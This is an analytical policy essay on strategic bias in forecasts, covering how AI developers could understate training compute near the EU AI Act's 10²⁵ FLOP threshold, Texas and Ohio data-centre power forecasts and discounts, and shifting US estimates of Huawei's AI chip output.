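By this approximation, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³, or 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is 4 percent below the 10²⁵ threshold. With 5 percent more tokens, the total is 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the Act's presumption of systemic risk applies. A user would find the two models practically indistinguishable.

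A low forecast lets a developer avoid expensive duties. Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception. However, Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a law firm's guide, notes that the Commission has broad discretion to reject the argument and that the obligations apply while it decides.

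### When a developer knows

The deadline depends on what the developer believes, and the Commission can't easily establish that. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model plans to use 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, but has learned from experience that final totals typically differ from the plan by about 10 percent in either direction. It has roughly a one in three chance of crossing the threshold. Few people would say that it "knows" the model will cross, so an honest developer could reasonably wait.

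A strategic developer could put itself in the same position by leaving its plans unfinished. It might approve the first stage of training and postpone the decision on a second, such as a long period of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. A second stage of 5 × 10²³ FLOPs would bring the total to 1.01 × 10²⁵. If the developer always intended to run that stage, it knew months earlier that it would cross the threshold. But developers also have a good reason to wait for the first stage's results before paying for the second, so the strategic developer's files could look like those of a developer that had not yet decided.

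Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed that developers should notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run. They also asked the Commission to clarify how certain a developer must be that it will cross the compute threshold. Contracts and internal budgets are dated, so under such a rule regulators could check when a developer committed the resources instead of judging what it believed. The rule would also require notice from some developers whose runs later fail or shrink, and it would be less effective when a developer adds a second stage of training that it had not budgeted for.

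In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring companies to report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. The government dropped the plan after President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. Under the rule, a company that announced the same large run in four successive reports without starting it would have left a record that officials could question. The EU notice creates no such record because developers give it only once for each model.

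### How much the estimate can bend

Once a developer has decided to count, the Commission's guidelines let it choose between two methods. It can calculate the operations from the model's design, as in the approximation above, or from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 30 days. The total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOPs at 40 percent utilisation and 9.85 × 10²⁴ at 38 percent, so a difference of two percentage points in an engineering estimate determines whether the model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs.

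PPC Land reports that either method must be accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate. If a developer reports 9.6 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.25 × 10²⁵. The margin allows for honest error. A developer that knows its total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ and reports 9.6 × 10²⁴ has misreported it, but an auditor who looked only at the size of the error would find nothing wrong.

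The choice of method allows a less obvious bias. Suppose the two methods each have a typical random error of 10 percent, and the errors are unrelated. A developer that tries both and reports the lower result will report a figure about 5.6 percent too low on average. For a model that used 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the average report would be 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The developer could defend either calculation on its own, and only the decision to discard the higher result would be strategic.

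Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two methods' results as one way to verify a declared total. Developers already have to keep records of how they made the estimate, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. If the AI Office routinely asked for both figures, a developer that wanted to hide one would have to falsify it instead of leaving it out.

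The definition of training can matter more than either method. For example, generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If our 100-billion-parameter model learned from an extra 3 trillion tokens written by a model of the same size, generating them would have taken 6 × 10²³ FLOPs. Adding that to 9.6 × 10²⁴ exceeds the threshold, even before counting the extra training. Erben and colleagues recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to the finished model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They also found that the link between training compute and capability had weakened, partly because newer models gain ability from extra computation while they answer a question. The developer of such a model could report its training compute honestly and still tell the AI Office little about the risk.

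The error margin allowed in compute reports does not help a developer whose model is far above the threshold. Austria's regulator puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Even a report at the bottom of the error margin would be 2.9 × 10²⁵. Only developers whose true totals are between 1 and 1.3 times the threshold can report a figure below it and stay within the margin. They are more likely to be smaller companies catching up than leading laboratories.

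### Do developers stop just below the line?

A developer can also avoid the presumption by training a smaller model. The developer in the worked example would have to cut its tokens by 5 percent, while Meta would have had to cut Llama's training compute by 74 percent. If developers avoid the threshold, an unusual number of models should therefore fall just below it, with a gap just above.

Such a cluster would show that the rule had changed what developers build, but it would not be evidence of strategic bias, because a company that stops at 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and reports that figure has told the truth. To show misreporting, an auditor would need to find models in the cluster whose true totals were above the threshold.

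Public data are poorly suited even to detecting a cluster of models just below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Digital Magazin notes that developers of proprietary models have not officially published exact FLOP counts, so the public figures are estimates. If an outsider's estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs could appear anywhere from 4.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁵. Errors that large would hide a cluster within 10 percent of the threshold. A single figure for Llama 3, nearly four times the threshold, does not show how developers behave close to it. It is therefore an open question whether developers stop just below 10²⁵.

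California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's 10²⁵. A developer near the EU threshold has no reason to distort its figures for either state, and one near the state threshold is already far above the EU's. If models clustered just below 10²⁵ only among companies that sell in Europe, and just below 10²⁶ only after the state laws passed, avoidance of the thresholds would be a better explanation than a habit of setting round computing budgets.

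A developer that keeps a model below the EU's compute threshold may still face the duties, because the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. The developer therefore gains less by stopping just below the threshold. It also has a reason to understate the model's abilities, which would then matter more than its FLOP count.

Developers can also try to get the systemic-risk threshold moved. The Commission has already changed a lower threshold, the 10²³ FLOPs above which it normally treats a model as general-purpose. It revised its proposed figure after a public consultation because it decided that small research models from non-commercial groups were unrepresentative examples. The reason was sensible, and there is no sign that anyone misled the Commission. But Erben and colleagues recommend that the systemic-risk threshold cover the 10 to 20 most advanced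 models and that officials review it regularly. If officials based those reviews on developers' plans for future training, a high forecast of compute across the industry would help raise the threshold, and a developer just above the old one could gain from encouraging such a forecast.

### Checking the figures

The AI Office has stronger powers to check what developers report than it did when these duties began. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. The amendments also gave the Office powers to compel information, carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, and a wider role in supervising AI systems built on such models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the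 unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers over them took effect in August 2026. A unit of that size can investigate a few suspicious notices thoroughly, but it would struggle to audit every one.

Checking a training run that a developer has declared is easier than establishing that the developer has no undeclared runs. Erben and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, and note that a company that rents out chips could confirm how much computing power a customer used without seeing the customer's model. That works less well for a developer that owns its data centres.

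Electricity use is not much help either. If each of the 10,000 chips in the hardware example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run needs 14 MW. A 200 MW data centre could hold fourteen such runs at once, or none if it was only answering users' questions, and its meter could show the same total in both cases. The meter can show only whether the data centre used the power that its builder asked for.

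## Data-centre power forecasts in Texas and Ohio

Power planners can check some data-centre forecasts against electricity meters. In Texas, the grid operator found that data centres used about half the power utilities had approved for them, and it corrected the forecasts it received. In Ohio, the amount of power requested fell by more than 80 percent after the largest utility began charging builders for their requests. Most of the evidence comes from official filings, presentations and meter readings, which don't record what builders believed when they made their requests.

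### How a request becomes a forecast in Texas

A data-centre builder in Texas applies to the local utility for a grid connection. The utility studies the connection and reports the expected load to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid for most of the state. ERCOT adds the utilities' reports to its own base forecast, which covers economic growth, electric vehicles, rooftop solar panels and large customers already on the grid. The state regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, considers the utilities' forecasts when it decides whether the grid needs a new transmission line.

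ERCOT used to count new large loads only if they had signed contracts. A 2023 state law, House Bill 5066, required the commission to consider loads without signed contracts as well. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025), by ERCOT's chief executive and two colleagues, explains that the law did not directly apply to ERCOT. But ERCOT changed its rules to match, and the commission approved the changes in January 2025. A utility can now support a load with a signed agreement, an independent forecast that ERCOT finds credible, or a letter from a utility officer. ERCOT can reject the independent forecast, but it must accept the letter as reasonable.

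There is a good case for counting unsigned load because, as ERCOT (2026) noted in June, builders can now finish large projects faster than planners can study and approve the lines to serve them. But the new rule left the judgement to the utility's officer, whose company earns a return on those lines, and ERCOT could do little to check it. Two of its forecasters, Lamb and Morris (2025), wrote in *Long-term Load Forecast for 2025* that ERCOT had limited data for verifying the letters.

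Between ERCOT's 2024 and 2025 surveys of utilities, the number of officer-letter loads expected by 2030 rose from 92 to 281, and the data-centre load forecast for that year rose from 29,614 to 77,965 MW. Part of the increase came from better coverage, because 17 utilities answered in 2025 and only 7 in 2024. With the officer-letter loads included, ERCOT's report on power supplies showed a 6.2 percent shortfall in summer 2026, in the hour when demand minus wind and solar output peaks.

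### Where the two discounts came from

In April 2025, ERCOT announced that it would correct the utilities' figures by delaying every new large load by 180 days, cutting new data centres to 49.8 percent of their requests and cutting officer-letter loads to 55.4 percent.

Vegas and colleagues describe 49.8 percent as the share of requested power used by data centres with in-service dates from 2022 to 2024, but they don't give the underlying megawatts. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025), by another ERCOT manager, shows that the data centres operating in February 2025 had approval for 2,805 MW and a highest observed load of 1,397 MW, which is 49.8 percent of the approved amount. (Butler's slide gives the "highest utilization" as 50.20 percent, which is actually the unused share.) Neither presentation sets out the calculation, but the match is unlikely to be a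 coincidence.

If this is the source, the factor measures only how fully completed data centres use their connections, because every data centre in the sample was already operating. It does not account for projects that builders abandoned or filed twice. ERCOT applied a ratio from only 2.8 GW of approved connections to a forecast of 78 GW. The sample also left out areas where city-owned utilities and co-operatives have stayed out of the state's retail competition.

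Many of these data centres were new in February 2025 and might have used more of their connections later. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a study by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues from the consultancy DNV and ERCOT's forecasting staff, suggests that this is less likely. The study used meter data from 54 sites, including 13 cryptocurrency mines. At sites with at least four and a half years of records, the average maximum load levelled off after two years at between 40 and 50 percent of the approved connection. Using about half of the connection therefore seems to be normal for mature data centres too. A builder might hold the rest for future tenants, or because its equipment rarely all runs at full power at the same time, without having misled anyone.

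The 55.4 percent factor is the share of officer-letter load due in 2024 that was in service by February 2025, so a project due in December 2024 that opened in March 2025 counted as a failure. Vegas and colleagues report that new large loads in the 2022–2024 group opened about 220 days late on average. If the officer-letter projects had due dates spread evenly through 2024 and each had opened at full size exactly 220 days late, 49 percent of their load would have been in service on 1 February 2025 and 56 percent on 28 February. Delay alone could therefore explain the whole factor.

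If it does, ERCOT's cut was much too large for a 2031 forecast, because a project due in 2027 would have been running for years by then even if it opened 220 days late. The April method may also have counted delays twice, since it applied the 180-day delay as well.

In June 2025 the commission allowed ERCOT to use a revised version for transmission planning. Haesler (2025), in *2025 RTP Load Update*, gives the calculation for a 100 MW data centre with an officer letter:

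100 MW × 55.4% × 49.8% = 27.6 MW

Multiplying the two factors makes sense if the first is the chance that a project opens and the second is the share of its connection that it uses. But if ERCOT measured "in service" by actual consumption, half-used connections had already lowered the first factor, and applying the second factor counted them twice. If the two factors overlapped completely, the right figure would be 55.4 MW.

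The June version also dropped the 180-day delay and counted contracted loads at 100 percent. A 100 MW data centre therefore added 100 MW to the forecast if it had a contract, but 27.6 MW if it had only an officer letter. The customer has a right to draw contracted load, so a planner has a reason to count it in full. But the rule is an odd way to predict consumption, because the 49.8 percent figure came from data centres already connected to the grid, and contracted projects resemble those more than officer-letter projects do.

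### The forecasts before and after

These corrections took more than 60 GW off the forecast for 2031, but a year later the utilities' figures were far higher.

| Forecast | Year forecast | Peak demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilities' figures, April 2025 | 2031 | 218 GW |
| ERCOT's adjusted figure, April 2025 | 2031 | About 145 GW |
| Adjusted figure for transmission planning, June 2025 | 2031 | 150–156 GW |
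| Forecast with utilities' figures, April 2026 | 2032 | 367.8 GW |
| ERCOT's base forecast alone, April 2026 | 2032 | 111.3 GW |

The exact forecast in April 2026 was 367,790 MW, more than four times the record at the time, 85,508 MW in August 2023. ERCOT (2026) published it because of new state requirements, and said in the same release that it believed the forecast was too high. The base forecast, reported in Reuters' *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth* (Sinha, 2026), is less than a third of the total. The other 256 GW came from medium and large loads that the utilities had reported.

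The April forecast for peak demand in 2026 was 112 GW, while ERCOT itself expected between 90.5 and 98 GW, according to Utility Dive. Utility Dive's *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (2026) reported a new record of 91 GW on 22 July. The forecast that included the utilities' figures was therefore 21 GW too high only three months ahead. The utilities' additions explain about 14 GW of that error, since ERCOT's base forecast of about 98 GW was also too high. Some of the forecast load may also have been connected but switched off, because cryptocurrency mines often cut their use in the hours that determine their transmission charges.

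The shortfall shown in ERCOT's earlier report did not occur either. Doug Lewin, who works on Texas energy markets for Google, said the grid broke its old record repeatedly in July without an emergency. He credited solar power, so both new supply and lower demand than the utilities had forecast helped avoid the shortfall.

### From discounts to an entry test

A new Texas rule lets ERCOT ask the commission to adjust the forecast using "actual historical realization rates" or other objective and independent information, according to Texas Scorecard. On 18 May 2026, ERCOT offered two ways of doing so, both described in its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026).

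The first option was another discount. ERCOT would take the computing loads that utilities had reported in 2025 as due by 1 March 2026, see how many had received power, and apply that success rate to the rest. The second option was to use only loads that had passed the entry test for Batch Zero, a new process for studying all large connection requests together. ERCOT recommended the second because Batch Zero would produce an actual transmission plan and the industry had examined its criteria more closely. The commission agreed on 18 June.

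ERCOT was then tracking more than 438 GW of requests, nearly 89 percent of them from data centres, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). Batch Zero sorts projects of 75 MW or more into three classes:

- **Base Load** projects have shown firm commitment. Depending on how they qualify, their builders may have to attest that they have ordered equipment, obtained site approvals and signed binding construction contracts. They keep their full allocation of power.
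- **Studied Load** projects have evidence of site control, financial security and a notarised attestation. ERCOT will work out how much power the grid can reliably give them, with results due in April 2027.
- **Excluded** projects have to wait for a later batch and, as Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* explains, cannot draw power until ERCOT has studied them.

ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW to qualify for the first two classes. The commission told ERCOT to use only Base Load for the adjusted forecast.

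A builder can offset a discount by requesting more megawatts, but a larger request does not help it pass an entry test. To pass, it would have to obtain the contracts or make a false legal declaration. The test mainly shows whether a project is real, not how much power it will use. If 10 GW of Base Load projects all open and use half of their connections, as earlier data centres did, they will draw 5 GW, and a forecast that counts them in full will be double the actual demand.

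The deadline may also have encouraged some builders to apply too early. Applications for the next batch won't open until summer 2027, so a builder unsure of its plans had a strong reason to join the first. ERCOT has since proposed yearly batches, partly to reduce this pressure. The Houston utility CenterPoint said that 14 GW of its own requests would probably be eligible for the first batch (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*).

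On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered "a comprehensive verification and audit" of data centres seeking grid connections. ERCOT (2026) told the commission that it had stopped approving new power supplies to large data centres and cryptocurrency mines, and would postpone the adjusted forecast until it had verified the Base Load projects. It can ask builders for purchase orders, construction contracts and proof of financial security, and it will inspect some sites. Projects that fail verification or don't respond lose their place in Batch Zero.

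ERCOT also wants details of any substantially similar requests a builder has made, which could help it find duplicates. But even a complete set of contracts would not show how much power the builder privately expected to use.

ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the commission will consider the findings on 17 December 2026. Shortly before the first deadline, 95 percent of the projects had answered ERCOT's questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*. Of more than 400 projects, only six had indicated they were open to publishing their individual answers. Outside researchers will therefore get mostly totals and won't be able to match a builder's requests with its contracts.

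### What Ohio charges for a request

AEP Ohio belongs to American Electric Power (AEP), which has utilities in several states, including Texas. By summer 2025, AEP Ohio had stopped taking on new data centres because 50 customers wanted a total of 30 GW, according to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026). On 9 July, the state regulator ordered it to lift the moratorium and introduce a special tariff for data centres (PUCO, 2025).

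The tariff applies to new data centres of 25 MW or more. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets out the main terms:

- The builder must control a site and pay between $10,000 and $100,000 for a study.
- Its monthly minimum bill covers up to 85 percent of its contracted capacity, and the full 85 percent at most large sites.
- The contract lasts for a ramp-up period of up to four years plus another eight.
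- The builder must provide collateral worth half of the minimum charges for the whole contract, unless it has a strong credit rating and cash of more than ten times that amount.
- It can leave early only after the fifth year following the ramp-up, and must pay another three years of minimum charges.

A firm that contracts for 200 MW and uses 100 would be billed for 170. On a 12-year contract, the collateral equals nearly six years of minimum charges. Under the exemption, the richest companies don't have to post it.

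When AEP Ohio began charging for studies, data-centre builders requested them for 13,022.7 MW at 36 sites. In February 2026 the utility reported that builders had signed contracts for 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. The total power requested fell by about 57 percent when the fee was introduced, and the signed contracts covered about 57 percent less than the study requests.

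The first fall is better evidence than the second that the original requests were tentative. The average site was 362 MW, so the study fee was less than $300 per megawatt, which would hardly deter a serious builder. Builders without a site also had to drop out. Before the second fall, builders had seen AEP Ohio's service plans and their financial obligations, so a serious builder might have left because the terms were too expensive or the power would arrive too late.

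Neither step shows that a builder exaggerated the size of any one project. AEP Ohio could provide evidence by publishing how much power each signed site originally requested. If every site signed for the amount it requested, the whole reduction came from projects that left. If many 400 MW requests became 250 MW contracts, builders probably asked for more than they needed, although a high price could also lead an honest builder to shrink a project.

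### Does the Ohio utility still inflate its forecast?

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members pay for the grid through their electricity bills, disputes AEP Ohio's claim that its new data-centre tariff is working. According to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), the association says that 30 GW was only ever a claim made to the media and that AEP never used it as a planning forecast. The association also says that the smaller total of signed contracts had not changed what AEP told PJM.

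The association also claims that AEP Ohio inflated its forecast to PJM by at least 3.3 GW. AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), a presentation to PJM, shows that the utility multiplied the 13.0 GW of study requests by 85 percent, the minimum billing share in the new tariff, to get 11.1 GW. According to Utility Dive, the association says the utility had previously used 60 percent, which would make the forecast about 3.3 GW lower. The law firm Vorys gives the earlier minimum as 65 percent, which would reduce the difference to 2.6 GW.

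The association is right that a billing minimum is a poor forecast of demand, because a data centre pays for 85 percent of its capacity whether it uses 50 percent or 85 percent, and raising the minimum doesn't make it use more. If Ohio's data centres used the same share of their capacity as Texas's did, 13 GW of requests would produce about 6.5 GW of demand even if builders completed every project. The share might be higher in Ohio, because customers there have to pay for most of the capacity they leave unused.

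AEP's presentation is also inconsistent. It states that a load must have a signed agreement to enter the forecast, but it includes projects that had only paid for a study. This choice was questionable, but AEP hardly concealed it, since it showed PJM the formula and PJM could have corrected it. AEP Ohio later told Utility Dive that it was updating its forecasts to include only load under contract. That change would cut the 11.1 GW roughly in half, even with the 5.6 GW counted in full.

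Both sides have interests in the dispute. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's energy group had supported a rival settlement alongside Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) points out that minimum payments raise AEP's revenue. Even the smaller contract total is a bold forecast. Added to the 12.2 GW signed before the tariff, it comes to almost 18 GW by 2035, in a territory where peak demand has recently been between 8 and 10.5 GW.

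### Other reasons why power requests shrink

Duplicate requests could explain part of Ohio's decline and part of the 55.4 percent factor in Texas, but they can't explain the 49.8 percent, which came from data centres that were already running. Fortune reports that both PJM and Texas lawmakers blame duplicates for some of the uncertainty in forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the large Texas projects due between 2027 and 2032 had no identifying information that could be used to check them, so an outsider would find it hard to count the duplicates.

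Some projects are late because the grid can't supply them. The consultancy Ascend Analytics estimates that more than 80 percent of the new large loads seeking connections in Texas will not have matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). Shortages of gas turbines are one reason. The governor's audit caused further delays. When ERCOT stopped approving new supplies, 17 large data centres and mines with a planned peak of 6.6 GW had completed every other step. If ERCOT later compares their due dates with their opening dates, it will find a gap that the state partly caused.

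Slow ramp-up probably explains only a small part of the 49.8 percent, because even the older sites levelled off at about half of their approved connections. A first-year reading would still understate what some sites eventually use. Half of the cloud data centres that Rosenberg and colleagues studied began computing within 88 days of first drawing power, but one in ten took more than 1,042 days.

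In Ohio, price may be the simplest explanation. An honest builder planning a 200 MW data centre, with a 60 percent chance of finding a tenant, might reasonably file a free request but refuse to promise up to 12 years of minimum payments before it has a tenant. If it withdrew, the forecast would fall and probably become more accurate, but the withdrawal would not show that the original request was dishonest.

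Builders may also have moved their projects to other states. AEP's contracted load in Texas grew from 13 to 36 GW between autumn 2025 and February 2026, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026). That 23 GW increase is close to the 24 GW that disappeared in Ohio. The similarity proves little, because demand in Texas was growing rapidly anyway and nobody has published a list matching projects in the two states. But if even a quarter of the missing Ohio load moved to another state, the tariff would have improved Ohio's forecast while reducing the national total by less than it reduced Ohio's.

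A control group would help to separate these explanations. For Ohio, it could be a similar utility that faced the same boom without a new tariff. AEP's other utilities are poor candidates, because regulators in Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia have also approved tariffs for large loads, according to Utility Dive. Texas applied its discounts and entry test across the whole ERCOT grid, so no region within it can serve as a control. Contracted loads there were exempt from the June 2025 discount, but they were already further along than officer-letter projects, so comparing how many of each get built would be misleading.

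In Ohio, the data centres that signed for 12.2 GW before the tariff generally keep their older, looser terms, while those that signed for 5.6 GW under it have the new terms. Once both groups have been running for several years, AEP Ohio could compare how much of their contracted power they use. If the newer group used 75 percent and the older group 50 percent, the higher minimum would probably have discouraged builders from contracting for spare capacity. The result would only be suggestive, because the groups would also differ in age and in the mix of companies.

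### Did builders ask for more because they expected a discount?

No published data from either state show that builders or utilities are offsetting the discounts. The most suggestive figures are the Texas forecasts of peak demand in 2029. When ERCOT announced its discounts in April 2025, the forecast based on the utilities' figures was 197 GW. A year later it was 278 GW, 41 percent higher. An increase would be expected if builders or utilities were offsetting the discounts, as in the model where requests grow every round.

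But the forecast for data-centre load in 2030 had already more than doubled between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, before ERCOT announced any discount. Demand for AI was growing, more utilities were reporting, and the rules about which loads to count had changed. Any of these could have continued to push the figures up in 2026.

Builders also had little to gain from raising their figures to offset ERCOT's discount. ERCOT applied the discount to regional forecasts and planning studies, and the discount did not reduce the size of anyone's connection. A builder could benefit indirectly if a higher forecast led to new lines nearby. Utilities had a more direct reason to raise their figures, but that reason was also weak because ERCOT still accepted their unadjusted forecasts when it reviewed individual transmission projects.

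The data centres behind the 49.8 percent figure requested their connections before ERCOT published its discount, so they could not have inflated their requests in response to it. They might have expected their local utility to cut their requests, but there is no evidence of this. Their low use may reflect ordinary spare capacity, optimism or deliberate inflation for some other reason.

ERCOT could run a better test with its own records. From June 2025 it discounted officer-letter loads heavily but counted contracted loads in full. If builders or utilities responded by inflating their requests, officer-letter requests for new sites should have grown faster than contracted ones for similar types of data centre, starting in the second half of 2025. A complete offset would be easy to detect, because anyone who wanted a project to count as 100 MW in the forecast would have to request about 362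 MW. ERCOT would also have to check whether builders had instead signed contracts sooner so that their projects would count in full, which would be a more innocent response. The rapid growth of AEP's agreements in Texas is consistent with earlier signing, although the state's new law on large loads gave builders other reasons to sign.

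## Forecasts made by regulators and governments

ERCOT was correcting forecasts that utilities had sent it, but governments also make their own, and companies and legislators have to decide how far to trust them. An important one is the US government's estimate of how many AI chips China can make. If Chinese companies can make plenty at home, American export controls reduce American firms' sales and achieve little, but if they can't, every chip that Nvidia sells them matters. The evidence on these estimates comes from testimony, press reports and market researchers' counts. Research on government budgets and environmental rules measures official bias better, though in other fields.

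### How many chips could Huawei make?

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, told a House subcommittee that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend chips that year. He confirmed that this was the government's assessment (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). A week earlier a senator had suggested to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that China's output might be under 400,000, and Lutnick answered that it was closer to 200,000, the Taiwanese news site cnYES reported (Duan 段智恆, 2025, *華為AI晶片擴產受限？*).

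Nvidia, which wanted permission to sell better chips in China, gave the government a much higher figure. The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026) describes a report in which Nvidia estimated that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025. Nvidia did no new modelling for the report and relied on estimates from think tanks, consultancies and banks.

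In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip from 2023. A person familiar with the deliberations told Bloomberg Government that Trump had concluded Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance (*Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains*, 2025). Officials thought Huawei could make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, which cites the same Bloomberg reporting.

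The research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*.

| Date and forecaster | What the figure measures | Figure | Policy it supported | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025, Kessler | Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips in 2025 | At most 200,000 | Keeping export controls and paying for enforcement | Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips |
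| 2025, Nvidia | Huawei's AI chip sales in 2025 | 1 million | Letting Nvidia sell more to China | Same count; Trump cleared the H200 |
| December 2025, US officials, through an unnamed source | Ascend 910C chips that Huawei could make in 2026 | "A few million" | Clearing the H200 | Outside estimates suggest 1.1 to 1.4 million Huawei AI chips of all kinds |

Kessler's figure was a quarter of IDC's count, while Nvidia's was only 23 percent above it. The government's forecast was not necessarily worse, because Kessler was talking about production capacity, and a company can also ship chips from stock. Nvidia's report cited a stockpile of 2 to 3 million Huawei chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made and a Chinese intermediary had illegally diverted. If Huawei made 200,000 chips in 2025 and took the other 612,000 from that stockpile, using 20 to 31 percent of it, Kessler and IDC were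 both right. Nobody has shown that this happened. But Chinese AI companies can use stockpiled chips as well as new ones, so a capacity figure alone was a poor guide to how many chips they could get.

Independent counts also differ widely. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end chips in 2026, up 136 percent, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese AI cards in 2025, 1.8 times as many, probably because it included less powerful ones. Differences in definition can evidently produce large gaps even when no one deliberately distorts the figures.

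The December forecast of "a few million" 910Cs is harder to defend. DIGITIMES gives Huawei more than half of the Chinese total in 2026, or a little over 1.06 million chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei was aiming to make about 750,000 of its newer 950PR chips in 2026. Adding the 600,000 910Cs that Bloomberg said it was preparing to make gives 1.35 million. Huawei also expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, which would be 1.3 million chips at 2025's average of about $9,200 each. All three totals are well below the forecast, even though they include chips other than the 910C. Nvidia's report had forecast that production of the 910C would reach 50,000 a month, or 600,000 a year, so the officials' figure was several times that of the company lobbying for the decision.

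Within six months, the official view went from very few Huawei chips to a great many, and each view suited the policy of the moment. Kessler gave the low figure while testifying about his bureau's budget. It suggested that the controls worked, and he followed it with a warning that China was "catching up quickly", which supported his request for more money. The higher figure made the H200 decision look less risky. However, the higher figure comes from one anonymous source and reportedly describes what Huawei was *capable* of making, and estimates for 2026 are still forecasts. Officials may also have sincerely changed their minds, since Chinese production was growing fast.

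In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which deals with competition with China, quoted Kessler's figure of 200,000 in a letter to Lutnick, Kessler's boss. The committee was arguing against exports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, on the grounds that Huawei couldn't replace it. An official who shades a number can still be held to it when the policy changes. This is a small deterrent to misreporting, though it evidently didn't prevent the December estimate.

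The H200 decision has achieved little. Within days, White House AI adviser David Sacks said China was turning the chip down, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). The Wire China reported in July 2026 that Beijing was still keeping Nvidia out.

### How far behind is China?

The chips' computing power matters more than their number. Chris McGuire, who helped design the US controls, estimated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. He assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026, close to the officials' "few million", and still concluded that the controls should stay.

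The officials had compared complete systems instead. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips and competes with an Nvidia system that has 72. If the two are equally fast, each Nvidia chip does the work of about five of Huawei's. An official could therefore say that Huawei's best system matched Nvidia's while McGuire said that Huawei was far behind, and both would be telling the truth. Choosing the more convenient comparison can influence a decision as much as misreporting can, even when every statement is true.

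An agency has even more choice in how it measures a lag between AI *models*. Suppose the best released American model scores 60 on some test and American scores rise by one point a month. A new Chinese model scores 52, so it is eight months behind. An agency that tested an older Chinese model with a score of 48 would report a lag of 12 months. An agency that knew of an unreleased American model scoring 66 could report that the new Chinese model was 14 months behind. All three estimates would be honest, so an official estimate is hard to compare with an independent one unless both sources name the models and the test they used.

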